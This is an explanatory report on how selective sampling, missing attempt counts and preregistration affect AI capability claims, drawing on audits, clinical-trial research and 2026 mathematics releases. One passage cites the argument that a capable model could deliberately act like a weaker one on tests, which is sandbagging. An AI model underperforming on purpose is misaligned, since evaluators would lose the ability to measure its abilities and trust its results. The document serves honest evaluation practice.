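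The computing budget alone can change how capable a model appears. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's chance of completing it falls to 80%. For the best models, the figure was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

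No amount of effort fully solves this problem. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability but can't show that it lacks one unless the model cooperates, because a capable model could behave exactly like a weaker one. A developer who calls a model safe because it failed a test is assuming that the model tried, and should at least show that the testers tried to elicit the ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework half marks on this point because it listed methods such as fine-tuning and tool use but offered no evidence that they matched what likely attackers would do.

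Whether reporting the best attempt is legitimate also depends on who can identify it. An attacker who runs a thousand hacking programs can see which one breaks in, so a tester should count any success in a thousand. But someone following instructions for a laboratory procedure may need weeks to discover that the instructions are wrong. If experts pick the best of 100 sets of instructions, the test measures what an attacker with access to the same expertise could do. The result is useful as an upper limit, but it would exaggerate the danger from a novice working alone.

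### Papers that make AI look weaker

People can also select failures. If a model succeeds nine times in ten, a sceptic who runs it twenty times has an 88% chance of getting at least one failure to publish. In *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, one participant complained that critics shared bad outputs even more than enthusiasts shared good ones. The same person said that at temperature zero, an unlucky prompt can produce the same wrong answer every time, even if the model would nearly always be right when it generated several answers and ranked them. These repeats amount to a single failure, though they can look like proof that the model can't do the task.

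Failures are also weaker evidence than successes. At 95% confidence, twenty independent failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 14%, and only for the model, prompt and harness tested.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), the largest study of understated capability, audited 18,574 papers published between 2022 and 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, education, coding and other fields. It rated the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap in the papers was growing by about 4 points a year. Yet 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested.

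The size of the lag is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened about 180 days before publication. If they had assumed a full year, the median gap would fall to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a rated model, the median gap was 3.52 points. These smaller figures seem more believable as estimates of how far behind researchers were when they ran their tests. The gap is larger by the time someone reads the published paper, because newer models have come out since the tests.

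Many papers also left out how hard the researchers had tried to get the model's best performance. Among papers with full text that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on. A doctor who reads that "AI" failed at a diagnosis often can't tell whether a better setup would have succeeded. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change with a better setup.

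Gringras and Salahshoor's audit found no link between whether a paper's conclusions were negative or positive and how far the models it tested lagged behind the frontier. The audit therefore doesn't support the claim that sceptics chose weak models to get the failures they expected. Gringras and Salahshoor infer no motive, and slow publication, cost and limited access could all explain the lag.

Still, an expectation of failure could easily persist in these conditions. A researcher who expects a chatbot to fail may try a free version once, see it fail and feel no need to try a better model or prompt. She makes the same error as a developer who stops at the first success. The audit suggests that if she published the result, few readers could tell how hard she had tried.

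The overstatements in product launches and the understatements in journals don't cancel out, because they concern different tasks and reach different readers. For someone buying software, overstatement is usually the worse error, though she can expose it fairly easily by trying the software on her own work. Understatement is worse when the ability is dangerous. An exaggerated danger leads to unnecessary precautions, which people can later drop, but a missed danger may go unnoticed until someone causes harm.

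### Do untidy demonstrations give useful warning?

A controlled test can take months, and the public may need to know sooner that something has become possible. OpenAI's February submission to First Proof is a good example. The company argued that problems like First Proof's test abilities that benchmarks can miss, such as sustaining a long chain of reasoning. Anyone who dismissed the submission because it involved retries and human help would have been badly prepared for the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October.

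This is one case, picked with hindsight, but McFadyen and colleagues offer broader evidence. On five of six benchmarks, newer models were more consistent than older ones on the tasks they could solve at all. Newer models also tended to gain less from several parallel attempts, partly because they succeeded more often on the first. An ability that a model shows once in twenty attempts this year may therefore be routine for next year's models.

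The main objection is that readers take these demonstrations as typical, and a caption may not prevent that. Researchers know exactly which model they tested, yet about half of the abstracts reviewed in *Frontier Lag* generalised to AI as a whole. Small print under a video is even less likely to survive when people repost the clip. This is a good reason to put "one success in twenty attempts" in the headline or the video itself, but not to keep the result secret.

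An early demonstration meant as a warning doesn't need a measured success rate, but the success still has to be checked to make sure it is real. Kevin Weil's post about ten Erdős problems did not meet that requirement, and it gave people a reason to doubt the genuine results that followed.

### A test before publishing

Before publishing a best attempt, a developer can give all the attempts, in random order, to a colleague who doesn't know the answer and has only the tools and time that a customer would have. If the colleague can find a correct output, a customer probably can too. The developer can repeat this over many tasks and fairly advertise the resulting success rate, along with the number of attempts it requires. If the colleague can't find a correct output, the developer can still claim that the system succeeded once, as long as someone has verified the successful output.

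She also has to ask what happens to the failures. A failed proof uses some tokens, and the customer never has to see it. But in some of its eighteen failed attempts, the trip-booking agent may have bought the wrong tickets. A colleague could easily pick out the two good recordings afterward, but by then the customer would have paid for the bad trips. The developer could make the agent stop before payment and show its itinerary. Even then, a customer who has to read twenty itineraries to find two good ones may save no effort by using the agent.

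## How far can preregistration limit the selection?

A colleague can test a set of attempts blind only after the developer has chosen the tasks, the prompt and when to stop. Preregistration limits those choices earlier, because the developer makes a dated public commitment to the tasks, prompts, number of attempts and analysis before the results exist.

The developer whose agent succeeds on 30% of its attempts recorded 66% because she retried only the failures. If she had preregistered one attempt at each of 100 tasks, she would have had to report about 30%. She could instead have preregistered three attempts per task, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The score would again have been about 66%, but readers would have known that it was pass@3.

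Preregistration still leaves a developer a lot of freedom. She can choose easy tasks, rewrite the prompt as often as she likes before filing the plan, or make the plan so vague that any result fits it. Unless she also promises to publish, she can drop the project when the score disappoints her.

### The record in medicine and psychology

Medical researchers have used registries on a large scale since 2000, when the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large, publicly funded US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials had registered their main outcome in advance, and none of the earlier ones had.

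Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to call that measure their main outcome, as many as 14 of the 25 (56%) could have reported a success, almost the same share as before 2000.

The comparison can't prove that registration caused the drop, because every trial after 2000 was registered and other things could have changed over the same period. For example, there may have been fewer good heart drugs left to find. Kaplan and Irvin did find evidence against one alternative explanation, that later trials were harder to pass because they compared new drugs with established treatments. About the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%).

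Psychologists have gone further with registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they doubt.

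Preregistration alone has a weaker record than registered reports, in which a journal promises to publish the study whatever the result. When 193 preregistered psychology studies were compared with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, just under 70% of results were positive in both groups. The promise to publish may therefore matter as much as the plan, and a developer who files a plan but can still withhold the result has made no such promise.

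Researchers also depart from their plans. In *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) found that 130 of 389 registered trials (33%) had changed a main outcome by the time of publication. Those trials reported effects about 16% larger than the others, measured as odds ratios, but excluding trials with more than two groups nearly eliminated the difference. In *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), the TARG Meta-Research Group pooled evidence on 6,314 studies and estimated that between 29% and 37% had a mismatch in a main outcome. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found a major mismatch in 27% of 285 registered trials in gastroenterology and liver journals, most often in the timing of the outcome measurement.

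### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for behavioural experiments on AI agents, and most of its fields also suit capability demonstrations. Researchers record the exact model version, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" rather than "GPT-4", and the date of access, since a company can change how a model behaves without changing its name. For a model with downloadable weights, they identify the exact file and any compression. They also fix the temperature and other sampling settings, the token and time limits, and the number of retries.

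The preregistration plan quotes the prompts word for word, including standing instructions and worked examples. If the agent can look things up, the plan names the documents and explains how the software chooses among them.

The exclusion rules cover refused, malformed and filtered outputs. A researcher can reasonably drop a refusal, retry it or count it as a failure, so she has to decide before she knows which choice helps her. If another model grades the outputs, she also specifies its version and the grading prompt.

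Researchers use the pilot history field to disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. This field is especially useful for capability demonstrations because readers can see how long the developer searched for her prompt.

The plan can include conditional steps. In Vaccaro's example, researchers commit to adding 500 tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, and to using harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90%. Researchers who want to show that a result holds across several models or wordings must list them all in advance and report every one. Researchers also separate analyses that test a prediction from exploratory ones, state whether they will share the raw outputs, and attest that they have not begun collecting data.

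### A sample preregistration

Suppose that the developer of the trip-booking agent has settled on her eighth prompt and wants to advertise the result. Her plan might look like this:

| Field | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | On new requests of the kind described below, the agent prepares the correct booking in one attempt more than half of the time. |
| System | The model version, harness code and settings listed in the attached files. The team will not change them before the test ends. |
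| Tasks | After the team files this plan, a travel agent from another company writes 100 requests for round trips on five named airline websites. The team does not see them before the run. |
| Prompt | The attached text, word for word. Only the customer's request changes. |
| Attempts | One per request, with a limit of 30 minutes. The harness may reload a page up to three times but may not restart the task. |
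| Success | The airports, dates, passenger names and price on the final page all match the request. A script checks them. The agent stops before paying. |
| Exclusions | Only requests during which a separate monitor finds the website down. The travel agent replaces each one, and the team lists them. Refusals, crashes and timeouts count as failures. |
| Pilot history | Eight prompts, one model, and 160 attempts at 20 practice trips. The final prompt succeeded on 13 of the 20. |
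| Analysis | The share of the 100 requests that succeed, with a 95% confidence interval. The team will say that the agent "gets most bookings right" only if at least 60 succeed. |
| Publication | The score and all 100 recordings, within 30 days, whatever the result. The launch video shows one success drawn at random, with the score on screen. |

An agent that succeeds half the time would reach 60 successes by luck only about 3% of the time, while one that succeeds 70% of the time would reach 60 about 99% of the time. The monitor checks the website without knowing whether the agent succeeded, so the team can't blame the website only when the agent fails. The video still shows a success, but the team has written down its selection rule and viewers can see the score.

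### Running first and filing later

Anyone can run a released model at any time, so a developer could secretly test it on her tasks, find a setup that works and then file the plan. A clinical researcher can't know a trial's results until the patients have taken the drug. Yet late filing happens even in medicine, where a trial takes far longer than an agent's run. Of the 559 published trials that Chen, Li and colleagues checked, researchers had registered 92 (16.5%) only after the study ended.

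Vaccaro relies on the attestation and the pilot history to discourage this. A dishonest developer can falsify both, but she then leaves a false public statement that a colleague or a log could expose. Sincere developers are harder to guard against, because someone who thinks of her first fifty runs as setup can honestly attest that she has not begun the test, and may not think to list those runs as pilots.

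Thomas and colleagues avoid relying on anyone's word by testing a model that does not yet exist. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, file it with rules for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. The rules must be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new release qualifies. They can include a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and should specify what happens if the model doesn't give usable answers.

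The protocol is for research that uses language models to label data. Thomas and colleagues tested it on 20 models with 11 combinations of prompts and settings. They used the peer reviews and food diaries described earlier, which contained no true effect. A result counted as false if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

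| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False results checked on a later model | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| False results on the last model before filing | 1 | 6 |
| Failed to carry over to the first model after filing | 1 | 5 |

The last two rows come from a prospective test. Thomas and colleagues filed their own plan on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven combinations that had given a false result on GPT-5.4 did not give one on Grok.

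This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that only guessed would pass the 53% threshold about 31% of the time. If the six diary combinations were independent, at least five of them would fail to carry over by chance about 40% of the time. The one false result on the reviews disappeared because Grok labelled two reviews as AI-written, while GPT-5.4 had labelled four. Grok also gave four new false results, with combinations that had given none on GPT-5.4.

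Those new false results suggest that the commitment matters more than the change of model. Suppose each of the 11 combinations has an independent 31% chance of giving a false result on a new model. A researcher who can try them all has a 98% chance of finding at least one false result, compared with 31% for a researcher who committed to one combination in advance. With a threshold of 59%, which corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, the committed researcher's chance would be about 4%. Thomas and colleagues similarly argue against simply waiting for a newer model. Four of the six models released after they filed still gave a false result with at least one combination.

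A researcher would not have gained much by trying to beat the protocol. Even if she had filed the combination with the most extreme result on the current model, or the one that had produced false results on the most models so far, at least 60% of the false results would have failed to carry over. When Thomas and colleagues considered one company's models at a time, at least half still failed, though some of these samples were small. The protocol also kept genuine effects. When they resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the difference appeared on the next model about as often as in a repeat test on the same model.

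### Why capability claims need unseen tasks

In a labelling study, the claim is about the reviews or the diaries, and the model is only an instrument. If the claim is true, labels from the next good model should support it too. A capability claim is about the model itself, so testing a later model can't confirm it. Suppose a developer says that her agent gets most bookings right, but it gets only 30% right. If the next model gets 70% right, running her plan on that model would seem to confirm her false claim.

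For capability claims, the tasks must therefore be created after the developer files the plan. In the sample plan, the travel agent writes the requests afterwards, so secret runs do little harm. The team can practise on thousands of other trips, but it will benefit only from improvements that carry over to new bookings, and handling new bookings is the ability it wants to advertise. In the earlier example of ten prompts, a test on unseen tasks would have removed nearly all of the winner's 23-point lead.

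Some fields regularly produce new tasks, such as the software faults programmers find every day and the problems mathematics competitions set every year. But new tasks may be easier or harder than the developer expected, or nearly identical to old ones, so the plan has to specify their type and source. The model also has to stay the same between the filing and the test. Outsiders can confirm this for a model they can download, but not for one that runs only on the company's servers.

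Famous open problems can't serve as unseen tasks. A company could try 200 of them in secret, solve ten, and then preregister an attempt at those ten. All ten proofs would be valid, but the 100% success rate would be meaningless. To get a meaningful rate, someone outside the company would have to choose the problems after the company had fixed its model and methods.

### Does it slow exploration?

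Preregistration takes time. Researchers using the next-model protocol between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited an average of 14.5 days for a new model (median 10.3). In a capability test, the delay comes instead from preparing new tasks, and someone could probably write a hundred trip requests within a few days.

A more serious worry is that researchers who have to follow a plan will miss surprises. Vaccaro replies that they can explore freely if they label the results as exploratory, and can then preregister a second test to confirm anything interesting. That is a good answer for reliability claims, but an existence claim needn't wait for a second test once someone has checked the output. Preregistration is most worth the trouble when a company wants to advertise a success rate that customers will rely on.

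Horton, Filippas and Manning doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro responds that the low cost makes it more necessary. Reviews of existing studies are also easy to redo, and researchers now widely endorse registering those in advance. Publishing the code isn't enough, because it leaves out the versions before the final one.

### Can developers game it, and does anyone check?

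A developer could file many plans privately and publish only the one that succeeded. Registries make this harder. According to Thomas and colleagues, AsPredicted blocks plans that are nearly identical to earlier ones, and the Open Science Framework eventually makes every plan public. A reader can then look for plans that never led to a published result.

A developer could also claim a preregistration that doesn't cover the result. In 2024 the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper by Protzko and colleagues that had credited practices such as preregistration with making findings highly replicable. One of its authors headed the Center for Open Science, a leading advocate of preregistration. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the retraction notice, which cited a "lack of preregistration for measures and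 analyses supporting the titular claim", although the paper had said that these were preregistered.

Hullman, who reviewed the case for the journal, looked for preregistrations of the project's pilot studies and found only a handful. She thought the authors had forced untidy evidence into a success story. Outsiders couldn't tell from the files what the authors believed, but they could see that the paper didn't match the plan. The investigation still took more than seven months.

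Most plans receive much less scrutiny. In *Some Data Indicating that Editors and Reviewers Do Not Check Preregistrations*, Syed examined the published reviews of 201 preregistered articles. An editor or reviewer mentioned the preregistration in 43% of cases, reported opening it in 14%, and explicitly compared it with the paper in 10%. Others may have checked without saying so. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years.

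Giving reviewers the registered plan doesn't seem to be enough. Jones, Adams and colleagues, in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, arranged for 13 medical journals to send reviewers a sheet showing each trial's registered main outcome. The published outcome matched one clearly registered in advance in 40% of accepted papers with the sheet and 38% without it. Assigning one reviewer to compare the plan with the paper may work better. Two journals tried this on 21 manuscripts, and the authors dealt with most of the problems these reviewers raised, though the trial had no comparison group.

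Many researchers also didn't register their trials even after leading medical journals began requiring advance registration in 2005. *Registration of published randomized trials* (Trinquart, Dunn and Bourgeois, 2018) estimated that the share of published trials with any registration rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. When AI developers announce results in blog posts, no journal can turn them away for not registering.

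Software could make it less work to check papers against their preregistered plans. Cummins and colleagues built RegCheck, in which a user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcome. The program finds the relevant passages in the plan and the paper, then uses a language model to determine whether they agree. The user sees the passages and can override the result. They are still evaluating the tool, and it can't help much with plans too vague to contradict, which they say are common.

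A plan for a capability demonstration should be easier to check than one for a psychology study, because much of it is exact. A short program could confirm that the prompt and the number of attempts in the developer's log match the plan, but not that the developer made no other attempts at the same tasks.

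## What must developers disclose for readers to correct for selection?

Most capability demonstrations have no preregistered plan, so readers depend on what the developer tells them afterwards. In a sampling disclosure, the developer reports how many attempts she made, under what settings, and how she chose which ones to show. The disclosure can be short, and the table gives a minimum version for a trip-booking agent, with invented entries.

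| Item | Example entry | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks tried | Six trips | The share of tasks solved at least once: one in six |
| Attempts per task | 20 at each trip, with 2 successes on one trip and none on the rest | The success rate: 10% on the trip shown, 1.7% overall |
| Selection rule | The video shows the faster of the two successes | Whether the recording is typical even of the successes |
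| Prompt history | Three earlier prompts, with 60 attempts and no successes | How long the search for a working prompt took |
| Settings | Model version, harness, temperature, 30-minute limit | Whether a rerun would test the same system |
| Compute cost | $90 in total, at $0.50 an attempt | The cost per success, $45, and whether the attempt count adds up |
| Human interventions | Someone closed a pop-up window during one success | How many successes the agent achieved alone: one |
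| Grading method | A script compares the final page with the request | How many false successes to expect |

The entries are most useful together. If the script wrongly passes 1% of failed bookings, it will produce about one false success in 118 failures, so one of the team's two recorded successes may be false. Readers can also use the cost to check the number of attempts. At $0.50 each, $90 pays for 180 attempts, which matches the 120 with the final prompt plus the 60 before it. If the team had reported the same bill but only 20 attempts, a reader could ask how it spent the other $80.

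### What the attempt count proves

Suppose a developer shows one success and says that it came from k attempts. The 95% lower bound on the true success rate is the rate at which pass@k, the chance of at least one success, is exactly 5%, since at any lower rate a success would have been even less likely:

1 − 0.95^(1/k)

The bound is 5% for one attempt, about 0.5% for ten and about 0.05% for 100.

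The number of attempts alone doesn't give an upper bound on the success rate, because the other attempts may also have succeeded. OpenAI's label on GPT-2's unicorn story, "10 tries", is one such count. Only the upper bound depends on what the staff did. Each bound in this table holds separately at 95% confidence.

| What "10 tries" could mean | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Staff generated ten texts, and at least one was good | 0.5% | None |
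| Staff generated ten texts, and exactly one was good | 0.5% | 39% |
| Staff stopped at the first good text, which was the tenth | 0.5% | 28% |

Only the first reading is consistent with a success rate of about half. OpenAI reported that rate for familiar topics, and English-speaking unicorns may not be a familiar topic.

If the developer gives the number of successes as well as the number of attempts, n, a reader can calculate an ordinary confidence interval. The Wilson interval works reasonably well even for small counts:

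(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed success rate, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Two successes in 20 attempts give an interval of 2.8% to 30%, and 20 in 200 give 6.6% to 15%. If the attempts are positively correlated, the real uncertainty is larger.

With the prompt history, a reader can correct for the developer's search for a good prompt. Suppose she tried eight prompts 20 times each, and the best one succeeded 13 times. An ordinary 95% interval for 13 out of 20 runs from 43% to 82%. Such an interval misses the true rate one time in twenty, and picking the best of eight results can make a miss more likely. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% error among the eight prompts, which raises z to 2.73 and widens the interval to between 36% and 86%. This corrects for the number of prompts, but not for any line she wrote to suit those particular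 trips.

### When the developer doesn't give the number

A reader who doesn't know k, the number of attempts, can still calculate how large it could be before the evidence no longer supports a claim. At 95% confidence, one success supports a success rate of at least 1% only if the developer made five or fewer attempts, and a rate of at least 0.1% only if she made 51 or fewer. The reader then has to judge whether the developer would have stopped that soon.

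Time and money sometimes limit the range. If each attempt takes an hour and the developer had access to the model for two days, she made at most 48 attempts one after another, so the lower bound on the success rate is about 0.1%. If she could run thousands at once, the two-day limit doesn't help the reader narrow the range, and only the total cost would.

The same method works when the number of tasks is unknown, as with the problems behind OpenAI's ten mathematical results of August 2026. In September theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, repeated a rumour that the team had tried "something like 500 problems". A reader might use 500 as one of several values in the calculation, though it is not a measurement.

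| Problems tried | Share solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
| 100 | 10% | 5.5% to 17% |
| 500 | 2% | 1.1% to 3.6% |

The intervals for 20, 100 and 500 problems don't overlap, so not knowing the denominator causes far more uncertainty here than chance does. The table assumes that OpenAI published every problem the model solved. If OpenAI chose ten from a larger number of solutions, these shares are too low.

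### Randomly drawn outputs and full logs

A success rate doesn't show what a typical output looks like, and readers usually want to judge essays, designs and videos for themselves. A developer can let them do this by showing randomly drawn outputs alongside her favourite. If ten random outputs are all good, the 95% lower bound on the share of good outputs is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%, whereas ten hand-picked ones would show only that ten good outputs exist.

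Readers can't tell from the outputs in a demonstration whether the developer chose them at random. She can number every output, publish a digital fingerprint of the file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents), and announce that the next day's lottery numbers will determine which outputs she shows. Anyone can then check the draw. The procedure doesn't reveal outputs she left out of the file.

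A full log is even more useful because it lets readers apply their own definition of success. Someone who cares about price can count every booking that cost too much as a failure, and someone worried about human help can discard the runs in which a person stepped in. The log also shows whether failures came in clusters, which can't be seen from a total.

### What mathematicians have asked for

Mathematicians made some of the most specific requests for disclosure in 2026, as companies announced one theorem after another. In June's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) objected to results that companies announce in press releases or blog posts without the information needed to evaluate them. They asked mathematicians to include a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" section in their papers. The International Mathematical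 Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

The declaration leaves the form of that section open and doesn't ask for the number of attempts. A mathematician could comply by naming the model and the computing time without saying how many other problems she had tried. Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in the field, describes the declaration in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) as an opt-in statement that leaves signatories "generous room for interpretation", which seems fair with regard to selection.

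In September, the day after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, Woit (2026) suggested in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians borrow a standard from experimental science and require anyone who uses AI agents to obtain a proof to explain in detail which agents, training data and prompts were used, and when. One commenter replied that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration repeatable. Woit answered that he wanted to let mathematicians understand and adopt the new methods, and that reproducibility was not the aim.

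The commenter is right about the theorem, but a company that announces a theorem to advertise its model is also making a claim about the model. Another commenter doubted that companies would listen, because mathematicians have no leverage over them.

Mathematicians have had some influence. OpenAI approached several of them about an external advisory board, and they agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts it. Its nine members, who include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, are unpaid, and AGMAI states that it has no decision-making power at any company.

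AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. It says a company that continues should publish, for each result that no person yet understands, the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated computing cost. The company should also document how AI came to be used on that problem. If it releases many results at once, it should explain how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" the models failed to solve.

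These requests cover most of a sampling disclosure, and the one about failed problems directly addresses the missing denominator. But AGMAI doesn't ask for the number of attempts at each problem. The cost of solving a problem could partly make up for this if it included failed attempts, but the statement doesn't specify whether it should. "Comparable difficulty" is also flexible, so a company could decide that a problem its model failed to solve must have been harder than the ones it solved, and leave it out.

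The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires authors to submit a checklist that asks how much computing power each experiment used. Its guidelines also ask whether the whole project used more than the reported experiments did, for instance on failed runs. If a project used ten times as much as its published experiments, a reader can guess that many runs went unreported. But authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and the checklist doesn't apply to product launches.

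### What developers release

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts a week after the advisory group's statement and said it had drawn on the group's recommendations. The table compares the release with the main requests that bear on selection.

| Request | October release |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | "An internal frontier model" |
| Prompts for each result | Prompts for 10 of 372 families of results |
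| Summarised reasoning for each result | Summaries for the same 10 |
| Time and cost of each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking |
| Number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems tried |

The total is the most useful of these disclosures for estimating a success rate. The disclosure of prompts is the weakest. Most of the results came from a single prompt, so the other prompts can't have been hard to collect, though OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to withhold them.

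The result on the Riemann zeta function and at least one other came from outside OpenAI's standard procedure. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) identifies the other as a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special class of geometric objects. It also reports that a person edited the zeta write-up for readability. Removing these two results from the 372 barely changes the success rate.

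The October release had gaps, but it was a large improvement on the disclosure of a few months earlier. In June, Simanaitis Says (2026) quoted Rodrigo Ochigame, one of the Leiden Declaration's drafters, complaining that OpenAI had disclosed "nothing about the methods, human-written prompts, training data, or computational resources" behind its latest proof. Jim Portegies, who convened the declaration's working group, told Scientific American that companies often keep key details private. Google DeepMind also left a long gap when it announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems. A peer-reviewed journal didn't publish the methods until more than a year later.

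Ding and colleagues found that developers of automated research systems release code much more often than records of their runs. The developers of only nine of the 24 systems reported any method for checking that results were new. The sample is small and came from a search that began with 125 candidates, so these figures are a rough guide to the field. Ding and colleagues also recorded whether developers disclosed how they selected results, but two readers agreed on this less often than on whether code was available. If two careful readers disagree about whether a paper states its selection rule, the paper probably doesn't state it clearly.

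To make such omissions easier to spot, Ding and colleagues wrote a checklist for reviewers that lists, for each disclosure, the failure it would expose and the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept. Journals could use a similar checklist for papers that test existing models. Many of these papers don't report whether a reasoning mode was on, which would take only one sentence.

### How an honest disclosure can mislead

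A developer can also miscount attempts. The lower bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of attempts, so forgetting ten out of 100 hardly matters, but reporting one attempt when there were ten raises the bound from 0.5% to 5%. The most damaging omissions are therefore the few early tries that someone is most likely to forget. OpenAI's First Proof team had no clear record of its own input after one week, and most demonstrations take longer to prepare.

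She can also define "attempt" in a way that suits her without noticing. If her harness restarts a failed booking up to 30 times before it reports back, she may count the whole sequence as one attempt, while someone else would count each try. Neither is wrong, but a customer whose software doesn't restart will get much worse results. Reporting the cost alongside the count helps, since three attempts at $50 each and 100 at $1.50 both come to $150. For a buyer, the most useful figure may be the total cost divided by the number of successes, because splitting or merging attempts doesn't change it.

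Informal tries are harder to account for. Suppose a model fails 30 times while a developer tries it out on her laptop, then succeeds five times out of ten in a formal test. The success rate is 50% in the log but 12.5% across all 40 tries. If she fixed a real fault before the test, 50% is the better estimate for the current system. If she only kept going until the results improved, 12.5% may be closer. Readers can consider both explanations only if she mentions the 30 informal tries, though a rough count is enough.

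Finally, a complete log may be too long for anyone to read. Editors and reviewers rarely compare a paper with its preregistration, which is usually only a few pages, so they are unlikely to read 10,000 transcripts. But they can check a random sample. If 5% of the entries contain a grading error, someone who checks 60 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% do, the same chance requires checking about 300. Software can help choose which entries to check, but the language model that Luo and colleagues tested with full logs still wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects.

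This is also a reason to put the most important numbers where people will see them. "Two successes in 120 attempts, on one of six trips" fits in a caption, and a reader who wants more can consult the log.

### Logging every run automatically

A developer who logs runs by hand has to decide which ones to record. Software can remove that decision by recording every run before anyone knows the result. The idea predates language models. Ding and colleagues point to the "Robot Scientist" programme of the 2000s, in which machines planned and ran experiments on yeast genes. The machines recorded their hypotheses and the origin of each result in a machine-readable form, so outsiders could trace each claim.

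For a language model, the harness could create a numbered log entry when each run starts, with the time, model version, prompt and settings, and add the output and cost when the run ends. A run that crashed would still have an unfinished entry. A missing number would show that someone had deleted an entry.

The developer could still renumber the entries after deleting one. The software can make this detectable by including in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so that changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the developer publishes the latest fingerprint each evening, an outsider who has the log can tell whether she later rewrote that day's runs. The fingerprints reveal nothing about the prompts, so she can keep the log private until she announces a result.

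Automatic logs would help most with sincere developers, who usually lose track of failures without deciding to hide them. Logs would have given OpenAI's First Proof team a record of what its staff typed, including informal attempts if staff had been required to use the same harness for everything. They would not record a colleague's suggestion over lunch or the reason someone changed a prompt.

A log also omits any tests run outside it. A developer can use a second account, or try an idea on a personal laptop and then run only the successful version in the logged system. If she uses another company's model, that company's billing records provide an independent count of her requests, but a company that runs its own model on its own servers has no such outside record.

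## What do third-party reruns catch, and what do they miss?

In a third-party rerun, people outside the company repeat a test and grade the results themselves, so they don't have to rely on the developer's log. They can rerun the same prompt on the same task, run the same system on new tasks, or design their own test.

Suppose the developer of the trip-booking agent publishes one successful recording. A travel company runs her exact prompt on her trip 100 times, and the agent succeeds 65 times. On 100 other trips with the same airlines, it succeeds 40 times. When 100 customers ask in their own words for whatever trips they want, it succeeds 25 times. Repeating her prompt removed the luck of a single recording. Testing other trips also removed the advantage of a prompt fitted to one trip, and using customers' requests removed the effect of her choice of airlines and wording. If the company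 had stopped after the first test, it would have measured a success rate far above what its customers would get.

The table assumes that the outsiders make enough attempts to average out chance.

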